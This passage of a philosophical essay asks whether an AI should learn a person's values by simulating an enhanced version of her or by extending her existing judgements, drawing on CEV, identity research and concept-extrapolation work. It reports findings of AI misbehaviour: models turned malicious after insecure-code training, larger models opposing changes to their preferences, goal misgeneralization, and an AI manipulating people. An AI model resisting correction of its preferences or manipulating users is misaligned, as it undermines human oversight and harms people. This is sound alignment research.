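The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each step preserved 99.9% of the remaining verdicts, about 90% would survive after 100 steps. Allowing changes to reverse doesn't help much. If each verdict is either "good" or "bad" and has a 1% chance of flipping at each step, about 57% match the originals after 100 steps, compared with about 50% if each verdict were decided by a coin toss.

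*Eliciting latent knowledge* accepts that small errors might send the process "off the rails", but replies that human life carries the same risk. People's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and their future selves make the next choices. An AI that follows this process at least lets people be as cautious about changing as they would have been anyway.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the procedure is unusually reckless, but it doesn't show that the last person's verdict reveals what the first person valued. A woman of eighty may be wiser than she was at twenty, but we wouldn't normally say that all her present opinions reflect what she really wanted at twenty.

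A better reply is that some of the changes are improvements, which were the purpose of the enhancements. An AI that preserved 99% of a slaveholder's verdicts forever would have preserved some terrible ones, so a low rate of survival needn't be a failure. But in the version without reversals, Nadia changes 634 of her 1,000 verdicts. If she was originally mistaken about 200 of them, at most 200 of the changes are corrections, and at least 434 replace a correct verdict with a mistaken one. Every change could be an improvement only if she was originally wrong about at least 634 ordinary situations.

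A defender needs a standard for improvement other than the final Nadia's verdict, such as Arbital's requirement that the present person would endorse the kind of argument behind each change. If whatever the final Nadia thinks were correct by definition, every change would count as an improvement, including the effects of the murder pill.

The calculation also assumes a constant rate of change, which may be wrong. Suppose that 700 of Nadia's verdicts, including those about agony and deceit, are so secure that no enhancement changes them. The first step still changes 10 verdicts, but all 10 come from the other 300, and each later step changes the same share of the original verdicts left in that group. After 100 steps, about 710 of the original verdicts survive instead of 366. Enhancement looks much safer if changes become rarer because the person has fewer mistakes left to correct.

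Changes could also become rarer because the person has grown rigid. Bostrom wonders what Beethoven and Goethe would be like if they were still alive. They might have reached a maturity we can barely imagine, or they might have become "rigid old grumps" who talked only about the achievements of their youth. In either case, they could appear to be settling on their final views.

Yudkowsky considers letting a carefully chosen person, a "Last Judge", look at the final outcome and give a single yes or no before the AI acts. This would restore the missing comparison between the first stage and the last. But a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the year 2000, and Yudkowsky leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary. If the outcome depended on Q, the present Nadia couldn't understand what she was judging.

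None of Nadia's 1,000 original verdicts concerns Q either. Even if the enhanced Nadia kept all of them, that would show only that she agrees with the present Nadia about situations they both understand. All 256 extensions also agree with the present Nadia about those situations.

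## The view that enhancement replaces the person's judgement

Critics of enhancement think that when an AI makes the modelled Nadia smarter, it builds a mind that has opinions about Q and then credits Nadia with them. They argue that this amounts to consulting somebody else, however gently the AI does it, and that defenders are wrong to describe it as removing an obstacle between Nadia and her own verdict on Q.

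### A wish that Nadia won't regret

Suppose Nadia asks a powerful AI to arrange the future so that she won't regret having asked. The AI could satisfy this by removing her capacity for regret, so she adds that Nadia as she is today must not regret the request when told how everything turned out. The AI simulates her, tells the simulation about each possible future, and rejects any that the simulation regrets.

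The plan has a problem when one of the futures contains Q. The AI can either redesign the simulated Nadia until she understands Q, or leave her as she is and tell her only what she can follow.

Redesigning her is risky because a person's reasoning and perception aren't separate from their personality. If Nadia noticed every sign of distress on every face, she might become much kinder, or she might learn to stop caring so that she could get through the day. Someone has to decide which of her dispositions may change, and they can't use an unaltered Nadia who understands Q as the standard, because there isn't one. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, calls it naive to think engineers could control intelligence without significantly altering the person who has it.

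A situation can be bad for someone who can't understand why. We don't let toddlers chew old paint, even though they have no concept of lead poisoning. So the fact that the real Nadia couldn't have taken Q into account isn't enough to justify the AI leaving her as she is. Her own wishes can't settle whether to redesign her either, because she can't yet judge what the redesign would lead her to think about Q.

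The toddler example also shows where this dilemma is weakest. Lead causes pain, which toddlers already dislike, so an adult can act for the child without asking what an enhanced toddler would judge. For Nadia, too, the dilemma applies only to Q's value in itself, not to its effects.

### A mind the size of a galaxy

Defenders of enhancement often want the modelled person to have all the relevant information, which may take far more than making Nadia slightly cleverer. A mind that could hold all that information might be nothing like a human one. For example, an AI might extend Nadia until she has a brain as large as a galaxy.

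This enormous Nadia has designed her ideal world, which consists of microscopic mirrors passing light to one another in elaborate patterns. When the present Nadia asks what the mirrors are for, the enormous Nadia names several concepts that no human has, admits that she can't explain the attraction, and suggests abstract jazz as a rough comparison. She thinks "no" is the closest short answer to whether anything in that world is conscious. The AI could instead create a meadow full of happy puppies, but the enormous Nadia insists that this would be a terrible mistake.

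The present Nadia would agree with her successor if she went through the same process, but this is weak evidence that her successor is right, because she would also come to agree with a competent brainwasher. The present Nadia cannot tell from anything she can observe whether her successor has found something precious that ordinary people are too limited to see, or whether the AI has produced a different person with strange tastes.

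Critics argue for this view by asking what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. An engineer could keep adding to an ant's nervous system until it became a galaxy-sized mind, but it would be odd to let that mind decide what is good for ants. A rock has no mind to extend, so the engineer would have to supply all of it, and any mind would serve equally well as the informed rock.

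Nadia gives the engineer far more to work with than an ant does, since she has reasons, second thoughts and opinions about how she would like to change. Her brain would still be a vanishingly small part of the final mind, but size alone proves little. An acorn is a tiny part of an oak, yet it makes the tree an oak and not a beech, because the growing tree copies the acorn's DNA, almost unchanged, into each new cell. Defenders of enhancement need something in Nadia that could play a similar role.

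Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that a fully informed version of a person may lack the standing to speak for the original. Becoming fully informed could change someone's character and concerns so much that the original would have no reason to accept the new self's preferences as a guide to her own good. The new self's greater knowledge doesn't remove this problem, because a stranger may know much more about music than Nadia does without knowing which music is right for her.

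### Standing and survival

The question of whether enhancement replaces a person's judgement resembles the old question of whether someone survives a great change. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that offers to move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is. If people are essentially their brains, replacing the brain destroys them. If they persist through continuity of memories, beliefs and personality, they might survive a gradual transfer, but a radical change of memory or personality could break that continuity.

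Whether a simulation of a person is that person matters a great deal to the customer. It matters less to an AI predicting what Nadia would think, because a simulation can be accurate without being her. If people are essentially their brains, even a perfect simulation of the present Nadia isn't her, but the AI could still use it to predict exactly how she would react to a surprise party.

Nadia may have no response to Q for the AI to predict, whether or not she survives the enhancement. The AI could make two enhanced Nadias by different methods, each connected to the original by an unbroken chain of memories. If they disagreed about Q, the AI couldn't use continuity with the original to decide which one to believe, because both would be equally continuous with her. Coseru discusses a related case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which scanning someone's mind produces a duplicate and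 leaves the original in place.

### If values sat in a separate slot

Suppose an AI's only goal is to make paperclips, and its programmers wrote that goal on a single line of code that nothing else in the system can alter. They could give it more memory, faster hardware and a better understanding of physics, then check that the line was still the same. The more capable system would have exactly the same goal as the old one.

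If Nadia's brain stored her values separately, in a form we could read, we could safely raise her capacities, because we could check that her values had survived. But we would not need to consult the enhanced Nadia about her values, since we could read them directly. Defenders propose to consult her because Nadia's values are not stored this way. They are mixed up with her habits, beliefs and ways of reasoning, and the enhanced Nadia is supposed to turn the mixture into something definite.

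Even in a moth, the same change can be described as correcting a mistake or as changing what the moth wants. On one disputed account, moths fly straight by keeping the moon at a constant angle, and the same habit makes them circle lamps. We could say that the moth wants to fly straight and mistakes the lamp for the moon, or that it simply wants to keep bright lights at that angle. Both descriptions fit the same wiring. If an engineer improved the moth's brain so that it stopped circling, the engineer would have corrected a mistake on the first description and changed what the moth wants on the second.

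This argument seems right about the extreme cases, but the paperclip AI might still need a smarter mind to interpret its line of code. Suppose it adopted a new physics that didn't include solid objects, as de Blanc's imaginary agent adopted one that didn't include atoms. It would have to work out what now counted as a paperclip, and rereading the line wouldn't help.

Nadia's values could also be partly separate from her capacities. If most of what she cares about stayed the same while her memory grew, an enhanced Nadia would be informative even though nobody could observe her values directly. Defenders then need a way to tell whether her values stayed the same.

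### The same verdicts on old questions

Asking the enhanced person questions that the original has already answered is the obvious check, but it can fail to reveal a change in what the person cares about. Suppose that, before Alfred met Doggo, an enhancement improved his memory and, as a side effect, made him care about wagging tails instead of consciousness. He would repeat all his old judgements about dogs, and the change would become apparent only when he met a robot.

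The check can also indicate a change of values when none has occurred. When the real Alfred learns what Doggo is, he reverses his verdict on an afternoon in the park, although he cares about the same things as before. An examiner could avoid this error by giving both versions of Alfred the same facts before comparing their answers. But the original Alfred would have to be able to understand those facts, and in the case of Q he couldn't.

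### Approval before and after

Suppose a novel turns nearly everyone who reads it into an egoist. It contains no false statements, and nobody has found a mistake in its reasoning. Nadia, who cares a lot about other people, learns that it would convert her too and decides not to read it. If she had read it, she would have been delighted and thought her old self naive.

If a change corrupts people whenever they would not have approved it beforehand, the novel corrupts its readers. But the same test would let people reject any book that might change their minds, including one that would have rid them of a prejudice. It can also permit a change it should rule out, as when Nadia approves a better memory that unexpectedly makes her less forgiving.

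Approval afterwards has a different weakness, which is that a change can produce its own approval, as with the murder pill. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* described a utopia for dogs in which people make the dogs more intelligent and remove their sense of a dominance hierarchy. The commenter thought that a dog wants to be the alpha, but the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Another commenter warned against equating "would not complain about after the fact" with "would willingly choose".

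An AI could insist on the person's approval both before and after a change. That would exclude the novel, and it seems a sensible precaution for anything drastic. But some people long to join a cult and then remain devoted to it for life. They approve before and after, yet their friends may have good reason to think that the cult has replaced their judgement with its own.

### The same result by different routes

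Path dependence occurs when a person's final verdict depends on the order or route by which they learn or are enhanced. This can happen even when every route contains the same lessons.

Give Nadia's attitude to Q a score from 0, strongly against, to 100, strongly in favour, and suppose the modelled Nadia starts at 50. One course of lessons moves her halfway from wherever she is towards 100. Another moves her halfway towards 0. The order then decides the outcome:

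- Favourable course first: 50 → 75 → 37.5
- Unfavourable course first: 50 → 25 → 62.5

She ends up against Q in one case and in favour of it in the other. Repeating the courses doesn't remove this difference. Her score at the end of each round settles near 33 if she always takes them in the first order, and near 67 if she always takes them in the second.

Nadia might instead give every lesson equal weight regardless of when she heard it, in which case the order wouldn't matter. An AI could find out whether it does by teaching thousands of copies of her the same lessons in different orders and comparing their verdicts. If the copies disagreed, the AI would have no obvious reason to act on one copy's verdict rather than another's.

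Agreement between the copies would be reassuring, but they might agree for reasons that have little to do with Nadia. Many routes that include a highly addictive drug end in a craving for the drug. Similarly, a new faculty for representing Q might make Q delightful to anyone who had it. Every copy of Nadia would then praise Q, and so would every copy of anyone else. The AI could detect this by putting other people through the same process. Someone who believes in moral facts might welcome universal agreement as a sign that everyone had discovered the truth, but it could equally be a quirk of the faculty. In either case, we would learn little about Nadia in particular.

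People can also value something wholeheartedly after coming to it by accident. A woman who grew up in Porto may love Porto, although she would have loved Lisbon if her parents had moved there. Her love of Porto depends on where she grew up, but it is still her own.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill game and become chief, but who in other circumstances might have become a mathematician absorbed in puzzles about grids of cells that switch on and off. It draws a more radical conclusion from this case, which is like Nadia's, that there are no values such a person "really" has. A commenter objects that mathematicians may work on puzzles out of interest or for status, so the same basic priorities could lead to either life. This reply is fair when the two lives serve a common purpose, but it would support a verdict on Q only if Nadia's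 attitude to Q also followed from a purpose she already has.

### Changes a person was already going to undergo

A newborn in Porto can't speak Portuguese but is already disposed to learn it. When the child later finds a Portuguese joke funny, nobody suspects that learning Portuguese replaced its sense of humour with someone else's. Defenders could therefore say that an enhanced Nadia speaks for the present Nadia if the present Nadia was already disposed to develop in that direction.

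This seems the most promising of the five tests for the defenders, because it addresses Guardo's worry about dispositions a person would only acquire later. A newborn has no disposition to laugh at a Portuguese joke, but has a disposition to become someone who would. The later response then comes partly from a disposition the child already had, even though it also required teaching.

However, a baby is disposed to learn whatever language the people around it speak. Its nature doesn't favour Portuguese over Japanese. Nadia might likewise be disposed to develop *some* attitude to Q if she acquired the right faculty, but which attitude she developed might depend on whoever arranged her lessons. The test would then show that she was ready to have a view, but not that any particular view was hers.

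People are also disposed to undergo changes that nobody would want an AI to consult. Someone who inherits the gene for Huntington's disease may become irritable or apathetic in middle age, and this comes from their own biology as much as learning to talk did. Limiting the test to healthy development would exclude the disease, but then we have to define healthy development for a mind with ten times the usual memory. If any amount of rebuilding counts as development, the test again includes the person whose universe-sized brain lets them beat Magnus Carlsen at chess.

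The five tests fail in different cases, so an enhancement that passed all five would deserve more trust than one that passed only one. Alfred's switch from conscious dogs to wagging tails could still pass all five if it happened gradually, as part of growing old.

### When memory and character come apart

How much we should worry about such hidden changes depends on how closely people's values are tied to the capacities an engineer would want to raise. Nobody has enhanced a person enough to find out, but psychologists have studied what people think makes someone a different person, partly using evidence from diseases that affect one part of the mind more than others.

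In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine changes to someone's mind, such as a single trait altered by a pill, and to judge how much each would change who the person was. Changes to moral character mattered most, more than loss of memory and much more than changes to basic perception.

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same researchers surveyed 248 relatives of patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages social and moral behaviour while largely sparing memory in its early stages. Alzheimer's disease usually attacks memory first, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement. The relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia reported the greatest change in who the patient was, and moral change predicted these reports better than memory loss did.

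Memory and character can fail separately, which gives defenders some encouragement because it suggests that the two depend on partly different things in the brain. If so, a designer might be able to enlarge Nadia's memory without changing her character much. But damage isn't a good guide to improvement, because damage to one part of a system can leave the rest working normally, while improving one part may change how the others work.

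In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked young, healthy people which abilities they would take a drug to improve. Participants were more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to themselves, such as ease in company, than traits like memory. Although these answers show what people would be afraid of losing, they can't establish that a much better memory would leave the rest of the person unchanged.

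People's judgements of identity also seem to depend on whether they like the change. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after a brain injury. Readers were more inclined to think he was no longer the same person if he had gone from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. This is a problem for using such judgements to check an enhancement, because if the enhanced Nadia loved Q, her friends would first have to know whether loving Q was an improvement.

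Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that studies of this kind confuse becoming a different person with changing greatly while remaining the same person. We may say that a soldier came back from a war "a different man" and still expect him to repay the money he borrowed before he left. The objection is strong if the question is whether someone survives. It matters less here, since if Nadia survived with very different moral concerns, she could be as poor a guide to her present values as a different person would be.

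### Preferences in more capable language models

Engineers keep making language models more capable, so researchers can check whether the models' preferences change as well. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They reversed the order of the options to allow for models that favoured whichever came first. They used the choices to estimate each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model preferred it.

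More capable models had more consistent preferences. A model is inconsistent if it prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The estimated chance of finding such a loop among three outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. The preferences of different models also became more alike as capability rose, which wouldn't be expected if capability and preferences were unrelated.

The critics can claim some support from this, but the researchers compared separate models rather than enhancing a single model and observing how its preferences changed. They suspect that the preferences converged because the models had trained on much of the same text. If they are right, the convergence may be closer to the effect of informing people than of enhancing them. The models also date from early 2025 or before and were much less capable than those available now.

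Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much models favored a future in which their preference between two outcomes was reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes. Still, it suggests a problem with approval beforehand, since a capable mind might reject a change only because the change conflicts with its current preferences.

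The study found that a simple program could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. This doesn't show that a model has a separate part for values, because a property can be measured without being located in a separate part. The study also proposed retraining models to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reports that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. So a model's preferences can be changed deliberately, but enhancement requires raising capability while leaving preferences unchanged.

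Another experiment shows that training a model in a narrow technical habit can change much more than that habit. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and even recommended that AIs enslave humans. This effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The models learned much the same habit of writing flawed code in both cases, but the apparent purpose behind it was different.

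The experiment is an imperfect analogy for enhancing Nadia. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of author, and the training may have pushed them towards imitating a malicious one, whereas a person has a single history and presumably a more settled character. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a designer can tell which values an apparently technical change will affect. It also suggests that the same ability can come with different values depending on how someone teaches it, so the critics would overstate their case by claiming that a new capacity always brings particular values with it.

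### The comparison with education

Defenders reply that ordinary education, which Turner and Schneider count as a conventional kind of enhancement, would fail all these tests. A five-year-old can't give informed approval to fifteen years of schooling. The resulting adult has reversed many of the child's judgements, approves of the schooling partly because of the schooling, and would have had different interests with different teachers. Yet, as Bostrom noted, we count the adult as the same person.

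This reply does show that an enhancement can fail some of the tests and still be acceptable, so the critics can't treat each failure as proof that the AI has replaced the person with a stranger. They also need to explain why the difference between a child and the adult the child becomes is acceptable when the difference between Nadia and an enhanced Nadia isn't.

Proponents of this view can reasonably distinguish enhancement from schooling. Schooling changes the person who will live with the results, as when a child learns to love chemistry and becomes a chemist. In the proposals for AI, the enhanced Nadia exists only as a model. The real Nadia stays as she is and has to live in whatever world her enhanced self is predicted to prefer.

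Parents sometimes act on what a child will want later. They save for university and insist on toothbrushing, and most adults are grateful. But an adult can usually explain how these things served ends the child already had, such as avoiding toothache, or ends that people with similar minds generally develop. Billions of people have also grown up and can describe what it was like, but there is no comparable record for the faculty that Q requires, because nobody has acquired it.

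The defenders could accept this and enhance the real Nadia along with the model, if she wanted them to. That would answer the complaint about who has to live with the result. But even if the enhanced Nadia had the right to decide about Q for herself, her decision might be no evidence of what the unenhanced Nadia valued.

### An experiment that could decide between them

The two sides disagree partly about whether an enhanced person's verdict on Q depends on the values they started with, which is a matter of fact. If researchers could simulate people well enough, they could test this by making many copies of Nadia and of other people, enhancing each copy by a different route, and asking them all about Q.

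Suppose that each copy gives Q a score from 0 to 100. Let *B* be the variance between people's average scores, and *W* the average variance among copies of the same person. The share of the variation that comes from who the person was is then

*B* / (*B* + *W*)

If Nadia's copies average 70 and Alfred's average 30, *B* is 400. If each person's copies typically differ from that person's average by 5 points, *W* is 25 and the share is about 94%. If they typically differ by 40 points, *W* is 1,600 and the share is 20%. In the second case, an AI that consulted one enhanced Nadia would mostly learn about the enhancement route it had chosen.

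The defenders would need a high share, but it wouldn't be enough. Nadia's copies might all love Q because of the shape of her visual cortex, in which case the verdict would depend on her but not on her values. So the researchers would also have to change particular values in the starting copies, for example by making Nadia care less about other people's consent, and see whether her later verdict on Q changed in a way that made sense. They would also need to trace the process to check that whatever produces her present concern for consent was still at work when she judged Q.

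If the verdicts depended on the starting values in this way across very different methods of enhancement, the critics would have little reason to call the enhanced Nadia a stranger. If they depended on the method or the new faculty instead, the defenders should admit that the verdict came from the enhancement. Researchers could begin with language models. They could give copies of one model different preferences, increase the copies' abilities by several methods, and test them on problems the original couldn't understand. The results would show whether values can guide judgement through a large increase in ability, but not whether human values do.

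## The view that an AI can extend the judgement itself

If enhancing Nadia risks replacing her, an AI could leave her as she is. It already understands Q, so it could take the verdicts she can give and extend them to situations involving Q, much as a court applies an old law about letters to email without asking what a more intelligent legislature would have said.

People extend concepts like this all the time, and often do it well. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives the example of Americans who went from the statement that all men are created equal to votes for women. The men who wrote it didn't intend that, but Armstrong sees a fairly direct progression from one to the other. Physicists similarly extended the concept of energy, which changed a little after relativity but is still recognisably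 the same.

Extending a concept to new circumstances requires understanding both the concept and the circumstances. Nadia understands her own concepts but not Q, while the AI understands both. This approach also doesn't involve building a smarter version of Nadia, whose different tastes could replace hers.

The historical examples may favour this view too much, though. We judge votes for women by values that the change helped to form, so it is bound to look like a success. Armstrong accepts that other extensions have failed.

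### Mapping a new model onto an old one

The most explicit method comes from de Blanc, whose imaginary agent had a goal about atoms but no longer had atoms in its model of the world after it adopted quantum physics. In his much simpler worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so square 4 has a utility of 1 and the other squares have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

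The method works like this:

1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the square the agent will end up in, and a table *A* gives what it will see from each square. A subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.
2. Look for a mapping φ that matches each new square to one or more old squares, with probabilities, and a mapping ψ that does the same in the other direction.
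3. Choose the φ and ψ that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible.
4. Give each new square the average utility of the old squares it maps to, weighted by the probabilities.

For the third step, de Blanc minimises a total error. In the form that fits his description, it is

Σₓ [*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ ψ*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣψ)] + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁ψ)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another and is zero when they match. The terms with *T* apply this measure to predictions about movement, and the terms with *A* apply it to predictions about what the agent sees.

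Suppose the agent is in new square 5 and moves left. The new model puts it in square 4. To check the old model's prediction, φ translates new square 5 into old square 4, the old model moves the agent to old square 3, and ψ translates that back. In de Blanc's best solution, ψ assigns a probability of 0.715 to new square 4, the right answer, and most of the rest to new square 3. This adds −ln 0.715, or about 0.34, to the total.

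A computer search can reduce the total by making small changes to φ and ψ until nothing helps. De Blanc ran the search ten times, and the best result was:

| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would have been worth about 1.5.

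The middle square has no exact counterpart in the old corridor, but it resembles two of its squares. Even a state that resembles nothing in the old model gets a value, because the probabilities for each new state have to add up to 1 and φ therefore can't leave any state unmatched. If an AI applied the method to Nadia, it would always produce a verdict on Q. That verdict would be an average of values she already assigns, so it could never fall outside their range, even if Q were worse than anything she has known.

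The match also depends only on how states behave and what the agent can see. Suppose an AI's new model contains conscious puppies and robot puppies that look the same and respond identically to everything the AI does. The method would match both to the single kind of puppy in the old model, and Doggo would still be taken to the park in the afternoons. If people avoided Q as they avoid pain, the method would tend to match Q with pain. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that things matter in the same way if they behave in the same way.

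De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be too slow for large models. He also raises the case in which an agent has utilities for only some of the states in its model and must extend them to the rest. This is Nadia's case, but he leaves the problem to others.

### Several candidates instead of one

People used to define death as the heart stopping, which worked because the other signs of death came with it. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI trained on that definition, which would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong, one of the co-authors, uses the term *model splintering* for what happens when features that always occurred together stop occurring together, and a concept built on all of them no longer determines how to classify the new cases.

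His remedy is *concept extrapolation*. The AI works out several rules that fit the known cases and looks for new cases where the rules give different results. It then either acts cautiously, giving some weight to each rule, or asks a person to choose.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested this in *CoinRun* (2023) with a video game in which an agent dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained this way tend to run right and miss the coin when it is elsewhere.

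The researchers' algorithm, ACE, first explored 50 levels in which the coin could be anywhere. It received no reward there, but it could compare what it saw with the training levels. It came up with two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. One agent pursued the average of the two. Another pursued the coin, which a person had chosen after looking at a picture illustrating each goal. The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

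| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.7% |

This is a real improvement, although it was shown in only one game with a proprietary algorithm, and the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The person's choice was useful because people know what a coin is, but Nadia couldn't choose between a picture for "Q is good" and one for "Q is bad". The averaging agent is the better comparison because it didn't need anyone's answer, but its two goals were easy to combine, since an agent can try for both in the same level.

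*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a simpler fix for the same failure. When the training levels had coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth, the agent learned to find coins in any position. The agent needed only a little variety in its examples, but Nadia's examples don't vary in Q at all.

The AI also needs a way to find its candidates. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes pictures that show either two 0s or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit is a feature that could sort the pictures correctly. Unlabelled pictures narrow the possibilities. If many of them have a 0 above a 1, the AI learns that the top and bottom can differ and that it needs to know which one counts. An AI that had observed Q could notice in the same way that Q was absent from every situation Nadia had judged, which is already better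 than ignoring Q unknowingly.

Armstrong thinks getting the right rule onto the list is harder than choosing it from the list. The rules for Q show how the list can change the AI's verdicts. Suppose the AI considers only the three simple rules, under which Q makes no difference, counts as an extra good feature, or counts against a situation. If it gives them equal weight, a situation with Q scores 1 when all three of Nadia's own features are present, 2/3 with two of them, 1/3 with one, and 0 with none. The AI would then avoid agony and deceit, as she would want. When it averaged over all 256 extensions, every situation with Q scored the same. The improvement comes entirely from excluding 253 rules that fit Nadia's verdicts as well as the other three do.

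### When the candidates conflict

One cautious way to combine candidates is to add the logarithms of their scores, so that a very high score on one can't easily make up for a very low score on another. Suppose one candidate scores futures by liberty and another by freedom from pain. A future that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other has the same total as a future that scores 5 on both, but the logarithms add up to about 2.2 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so the AI chooses the second. Armstrong thinks many different compromises between such values would lead to very good worlds.

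Filan objected that some candidate extensions leave no room for compromise. For example, he wants his bank balance to be high. One extension of this wish is to always want it high. Another is to want it high until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and low after that. Once the blockchain reaches that length, every extra dollar is good under one extension and equally bad under the other.

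Armstrong replied that an AI should discard reversals that nothing in the person's life supports. The rest of Filan's values don't flip like this, and if someone asked him whether he wanted them to, he would presumably say no. This seems right, and it also rules out the extension that reverses all Nadia's verdicts whenever Q is present. But "Q is good" and "Q is bad" conflict just as directly, and neither reverses anything she thinks now. Armstrong admits that cautious averaging works badly when values are directly opposed, and he calls it a placeholder. He regards asking a person as only a stopgap for systems less intelligent than people.

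### What observation can't settle

More knowledge of Q may not resolve the conflict. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues that values are harder to extend than scientific concepts. Scientists refined the concept of heat and dropped vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. But an AI told to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering, even if its new physics has no place for it. It has to decide what counts as suffering now. Armstrong thinks that even unlimited observation and computing power wouldn't be enough to settle this, because the decision involves moral choices.

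He also distinguishes an AI that knows how people would extend a value from one that acts on the extension. He plans to build the second kind deliberately. It would notice when a situation was unfamiliar in a way that mattered to people's values, work out which features were relevant, make a decision, and then criticise that decision with the help of outside feedback.

The plan has few results so far. In one test, ACE learned from photographs of tanks taken on cloudy days and correctly separated the tanks from the darkness. Armstrong warns that an ordinary image model could probably pass such tests because it has already seen so many tanks, so passing would not show whether it can extend a concept.

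*Value generalisation theory of change*, an earlier post with the same main title, explains why consulting people doesn't remove the need for this ability. Suppose a designer tells an AI to act only on the uncoerced answers of well-informed people. Pointing a gun at someone is clearly coercion. But if a child were about to die and there were no time to explain, we would want the AI to tell the parent to act at once or lose the child, as long as it hadn't arranged the danger. The AI has to extend the concept of coercion before it can tell which answers to accept.

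### Human-like philosophy

Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) treats this as philosophy. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that philosophers spend much of their time extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, they might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then look for odd cases in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to know. They adjust the definition or their judgement of the case until the two fit, a result they call reflective equilibrium.

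Carlsmith suspects that for some questions, there is no objectively correct way to extend our judgements. For example, whether our moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs may depend on how we continue to refine our concepts, and other minds might refine them differently. We could still care that an AI refines them our way, even though we can't say exactly what our way is. This is why he asks for human-like philosophy instead of simply good philosophy. Teaching an AI to do it might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics.

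Besides her eight verdicts, Nadia has habits of reasoning from old cases to new ones, and an AI that learned them could extend her judgement roughly as she would. This is the best reply to the complaint that any extension of her verdicts is arbitrary. Her habits presumably rule out pointless reversals and explain why she expects agony to go on mattering. But she formed them by reasoning about concepts she understood, so they may not support any particular attitude to Q in itself.

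Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Most people object to brainwashing and accept a friend's honest advice, but are less sure about emotional rhetoric. A very capable AI could predict people's responses to what it told them much better than a parent can predict a child's, so it would constantly face cases that nobody has had to classify. Often it couldn't ask people to judge them, because the case might involve a million bots and a data structure too complex for any human to follow, or there might be no time. The way the AI explained the case might also determine whether a person approved or objected.

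In one respect this is easier than Q. Nadia already has the concept of manipulation and cares about it, so the AI knows what it is supposed to work out for her, even when she couldn't follow the details. But mistakes are more dangerous here, because an AI with a slightly wrong concept of manipulation might lead her to adopt the same concept, and she would then see nothing wrong. *Value generalisation theory of change* raises a similar worry about an AI that sincerely serves people's present preferences. If those preferences don't cover some new form of pressure, the AI has no reason to avoid using it.

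### How much has to be right

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI must extend every concept perfectly. He wants AIs that follow instructions and help people make progress, rather than one its designers would trust to run the universe. A concept then has to withstand only as much pressure as the AI puts on it. An AI that tries to be honest is less likely to end up in bizarre cases than one that tries to maximise honesty. An AI also doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing everyone would be wrong, and many other mistakes are survivable, as human mistakes about ethics have been so far.

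He adds that borderline cases often matter less. If someone values life and comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make it doubtful whether the pattern is alive also make it less like the things they value. This is plausible for the pattern, but it wouldn't have helped Alfred, because Doggo didn't seem like a borderline puppy to him. Q might not be near the border of any of Nadia's concepts either.

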